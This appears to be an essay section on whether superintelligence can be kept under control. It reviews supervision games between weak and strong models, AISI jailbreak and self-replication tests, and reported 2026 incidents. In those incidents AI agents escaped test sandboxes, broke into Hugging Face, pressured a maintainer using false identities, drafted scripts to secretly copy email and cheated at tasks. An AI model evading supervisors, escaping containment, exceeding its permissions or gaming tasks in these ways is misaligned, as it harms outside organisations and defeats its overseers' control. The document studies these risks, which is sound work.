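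The claim that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe but would not is a claim about alignment. Tests support it only weakly if the system can recognise them, so developers would need evidence from inside the system, for example from a reliable method of identifying its goals. Safety engineers are sceptical of present arguments about alignment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call on AI developers to rethink the foundations of their safety cases. Relying on AI advisers raises the same problem as the games in which weaker models supervised stronger ones. People need a reason to trust advisers that are as capable as the superintelligence, and the superintelligence may deceive advisers that are less capable.

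The ordinary method of writing a safety case may also fail. Long argues that applying it to a highly capable AI quickly raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. Unlike a reactor, a superintelligence might act outside the boundary that engineers draw around it, by copying itself to other computers or persuading an employee to act for it. It could also change the conditions assumed in its safety case. And engineers cannot exclude deliberate attacks from the analysis, because the system itself might be the attacker.

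A narrower claim would be easier to defend. Developers might argue that a system that runs on isolated computers and can output only mathematical proofs has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible failure during the next six months. They could list the assumptions behind that figure and ask outsiders to attack them. Somebody would still have to decide every six months whether the benefits justified the risk. If each period brought a new risk of one in 10,000, the total over a century would be about 2 percent, so developers would have to keep making the system safer as well as renewing the argument.

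## What measurements and incidents show so far

Estimates of the risk from a superintelligence have to start from evidence about much weaker systems. Researchers have measured how well AI models supervise stronger ones, and testers have timed how long it takes to break a chatbot's safeguards. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on other people's computers without permission.

### Supervising a stronger system

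Engels and colleagues have come closest to measuring whether control still works despite a gap in ability. They ran games in which one language model supervised and another tried to evade it. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, based on its wins and losses. The researchers compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

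The researchers expected a model's skill at a particular task to depend on its general ability. Below some level of ability, the model can't do the task at all. Past that level, its skill rises steadily until it does the task as well as anyone could, and more ability makes no difference, as with two perfect tic-tac-toe players. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern. If the evader's skill had such a ceiling, a superintelligence would be no harder to supervise than a less capable system that had already reached it. For the four supervision games, however, the researchers assumed no ceiling.

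| Game | The supervisor's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player among six | Supervisor | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Supervisor | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Supervisor | 9.4% |

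These success rates are estimated from the fitted ratings and already assume the best number of intermediate supervisors. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

The third column is more encouraging. In three of the games, general ability helped the supervisor more than the evader, so supervision would get easier if both improved by the same amount. People would need that kind of improvement for the hazard to fall from one generation of AI to the next. In the programming game, the evader gained more because stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, though they were no better at disguising a working flaw.

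Applying these results to a superintelligence assumes that the ratings would keep rising along the same lines far beyond the models tested, and that votes on a website would remain a good measure of ability. Engels and colleagues also tested each step of supervision separately, but a flaw in one trusted model could carry over to every model it helps to supervise. They had to instruct the evaders to deceive, and in the escape game another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded.

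They also suggest a way to convert a failure rate into a length of time. Suppose supervision passes to a new generation of AI at regular intervals τ, each handover fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control. The time after which people have an even chance of still being in control is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p).

With one handover a year, this "control half-life" is about 6.6 years if p is 10 percent and 69 years if it is 1 percent. The formula assumes the risk stays constant, so it would underestimate the half-life if supervision improved. People could also extend the half-life by building new generations less often.

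An earlier experiment, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises, likewise found that weak models can judge strong ones under some conditions, but not when the gap between them is too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that lets operators choose how many violations they will tolerate. It combines penalties from several weaker overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalties as violations occur. With a target of 10 percent, a stronger agent told to sabotage software succeeded 9.7 percent of the time. In a set of text-based games that record unethical behaviour, the violation rate was 10.9 percent.

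This shows that weaker overseers can hold a stronger agent close to a chosen failure rate, but 10 percent is an extremely high rate for anything that matters. The guarantee also assumes that the overseers learn of each violation promptly and accurately. They can tighten their control after a mistake only if the mistake leaves them able to.

Whether supervision can keep pace over many generations also depends on how hard research on it becomes. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model. In one example, capability A grows exponentially and oversight S grows at the rate

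dS/dt = θA / S,

where θ is the share of research effort that goes to oversight. The division by S means that each advance makes the next one harder. Even if all the effort went to oversight, S would in the long run grow only like the square root of A, so a hundredfold increase in capability would bring about a tenfold increase in oversight. Nobody has measured whether real oversight research gets harder this quickly. The paper recommends measuring it, and treats the ratio of S to A as an assumed, unproven indicator of whether oversight is adequate.

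### How hard safeguards are to defeat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading AI models since 2023. Its testers try to "jailbreak" the models, or get them to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of such requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

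Some systems took much longer to break than others. In one test involving biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. Breaking a system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. The UK government described the progress as "huge strides".

Both sides can cite these results. A defender of partial safety can argue that requiring seven hours of expert work will deter many attackers and give the company more chances to notice the rest. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view can answer that every system failed, that a successful jailbreak removed nearly all of the protection at once, and that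 an attacker who can spend seven hours ends up no worse off than one who needs ten minutes.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was uneven. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the differences in resistance. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. Companies can therefore increase protection by working on it directly, but they don't get it automatically by building a more intelligent model.

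Some companies control their models much better than others do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four models under identical conditions in July. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker launched by the company Gray Swan found similarly large differences in how often models cheat at their tasks, from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If any one of many systems could do irreversible harm, the worst of these results would matter more than the best.

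The strongest safeguards still have weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, so the two times aren't directly comparable. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. When a program can produce jailbreaks, the time human testers need is a poor measure of protection.

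The jailbreak tests concern people who misuse a model, so they give little information about a model that tries to escape. AISI's self-replication tests are more relevant. The best models' success rate on 11 simplified tasks, such as obtaining computing power, rose from less than 5 percent in early 2023 to more than 60 percent in summer 2025. The models were still poor at the later stages, which involve running copies on new computers and keeping them there. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves without being prompted.

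### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

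OpenAI could have acted earlier. Its technical report describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it actually carries out. A company may be able to watch its systems closely and still neglect to do so, or decide that it costs too much.

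The harm was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents exposed some private data and some credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, but that OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. California is suing OpenAI over the incident. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the suit, filed on 16 November, describes about 700 agents, 17,600 hostile actions and two weeks of work for Hugging Face's security team. OpenAI rejects the accusations as the suit presents them and points to the safeguards it has added since.

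The harm was limited partly by the agents' goal, not only by safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to their test and were not trying to break anything. Agents with a more destructive goal could have used the same access to do much more damage in the same two and a half days.

AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

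AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the incident doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real. But it concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, and that the margin between failure and success was narrow. It has since restricted internet access and begun to introduce monitoring that can block actions during a test.

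TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models got onto the public internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The article, written by an employee of a security company, argues that such discoveries are valuable because defenders can fix weaknesses before criminals learn to exploit them on a large scale.

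The failures continued despite the repairs. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Parekh (2026), quoting Axios in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That month AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

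OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour was an unintended side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

An October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs shows how a first fix can fail. The company gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch noticed. The experimenters then moved the agents to a copy of the site, but some found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

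### What the incidents can settle

The failures show that present control is imperfect, even at organisations that specialise in testing AI, but imperfect control was still worth having. Hugging Face's defences stopped an intrusion that OpenAI had not noticed, and a cautious volunteer kept malicious code out of a public project.

But in most of these cases people responded after the agents had acted on outside systems. That is often good enough for a recoverable failure, because people can replace the stolen credentials and repair the weakness. An irreversible failure could not be repaired this way, so a safeguard would have to stop the agents before they caused it. AISI contained its agents within an hour of the alarm, but they had already been active for about three days.

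The incidents fit Yampolskiy's argument that AI systems have done little damage so far because they have not been capable of more. They also fit Barak's argument that other parties can contain a dangerous system, since Hugging Face did so. The two arguments differ on what happens when the system is much more powerful than everyone trying to contain it, and none of the incidents involved such a system. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, as IBTimes UK reports. He did not claim that the agents in July could have done this.

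The published counts are not enough to tell whether the hazard per task is rising or falling. California alleges in its suit that OpenAI admitted to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, whereas the companies' reviews cover tens of thousands of episodes. The two figures presumably use different definitions, and neither comes with the total number of tasks. Every count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. An increase in incidents could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that companies use more of them, or that companies have started looking harder.

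AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These percentages are hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Treating each run as a separate trial would be the same kind of mistake as treating safeguards as independent when they share a common cause of failure.

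### What experts believe

Three surveys, all from before the incidents of July 2026, record expert opinion about the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who study or work on machine learning. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group regards AI as a controllable tool and tends to think the risks are overstated. The other expects future AI to be an uncontrollable agent with drives for self-preservation and control.

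Only 35 percent of the survey's respondents agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. Of all respondents, 43 percent thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, but 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

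The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Overall, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. This is the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that knowing more about such ideas would affect how people assess the risk. The link could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10 percent of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages may not represent the field.

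In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of thousands of researchers who had published machine learning papers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

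People who work on such risks tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and an average of 34 percent, for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100. Neither they nor the AI Impacts respondents were a random sample of people who understand AI. Estimates of the total risk also do not show whether the respondents think imperfect safeguards would reduce it.
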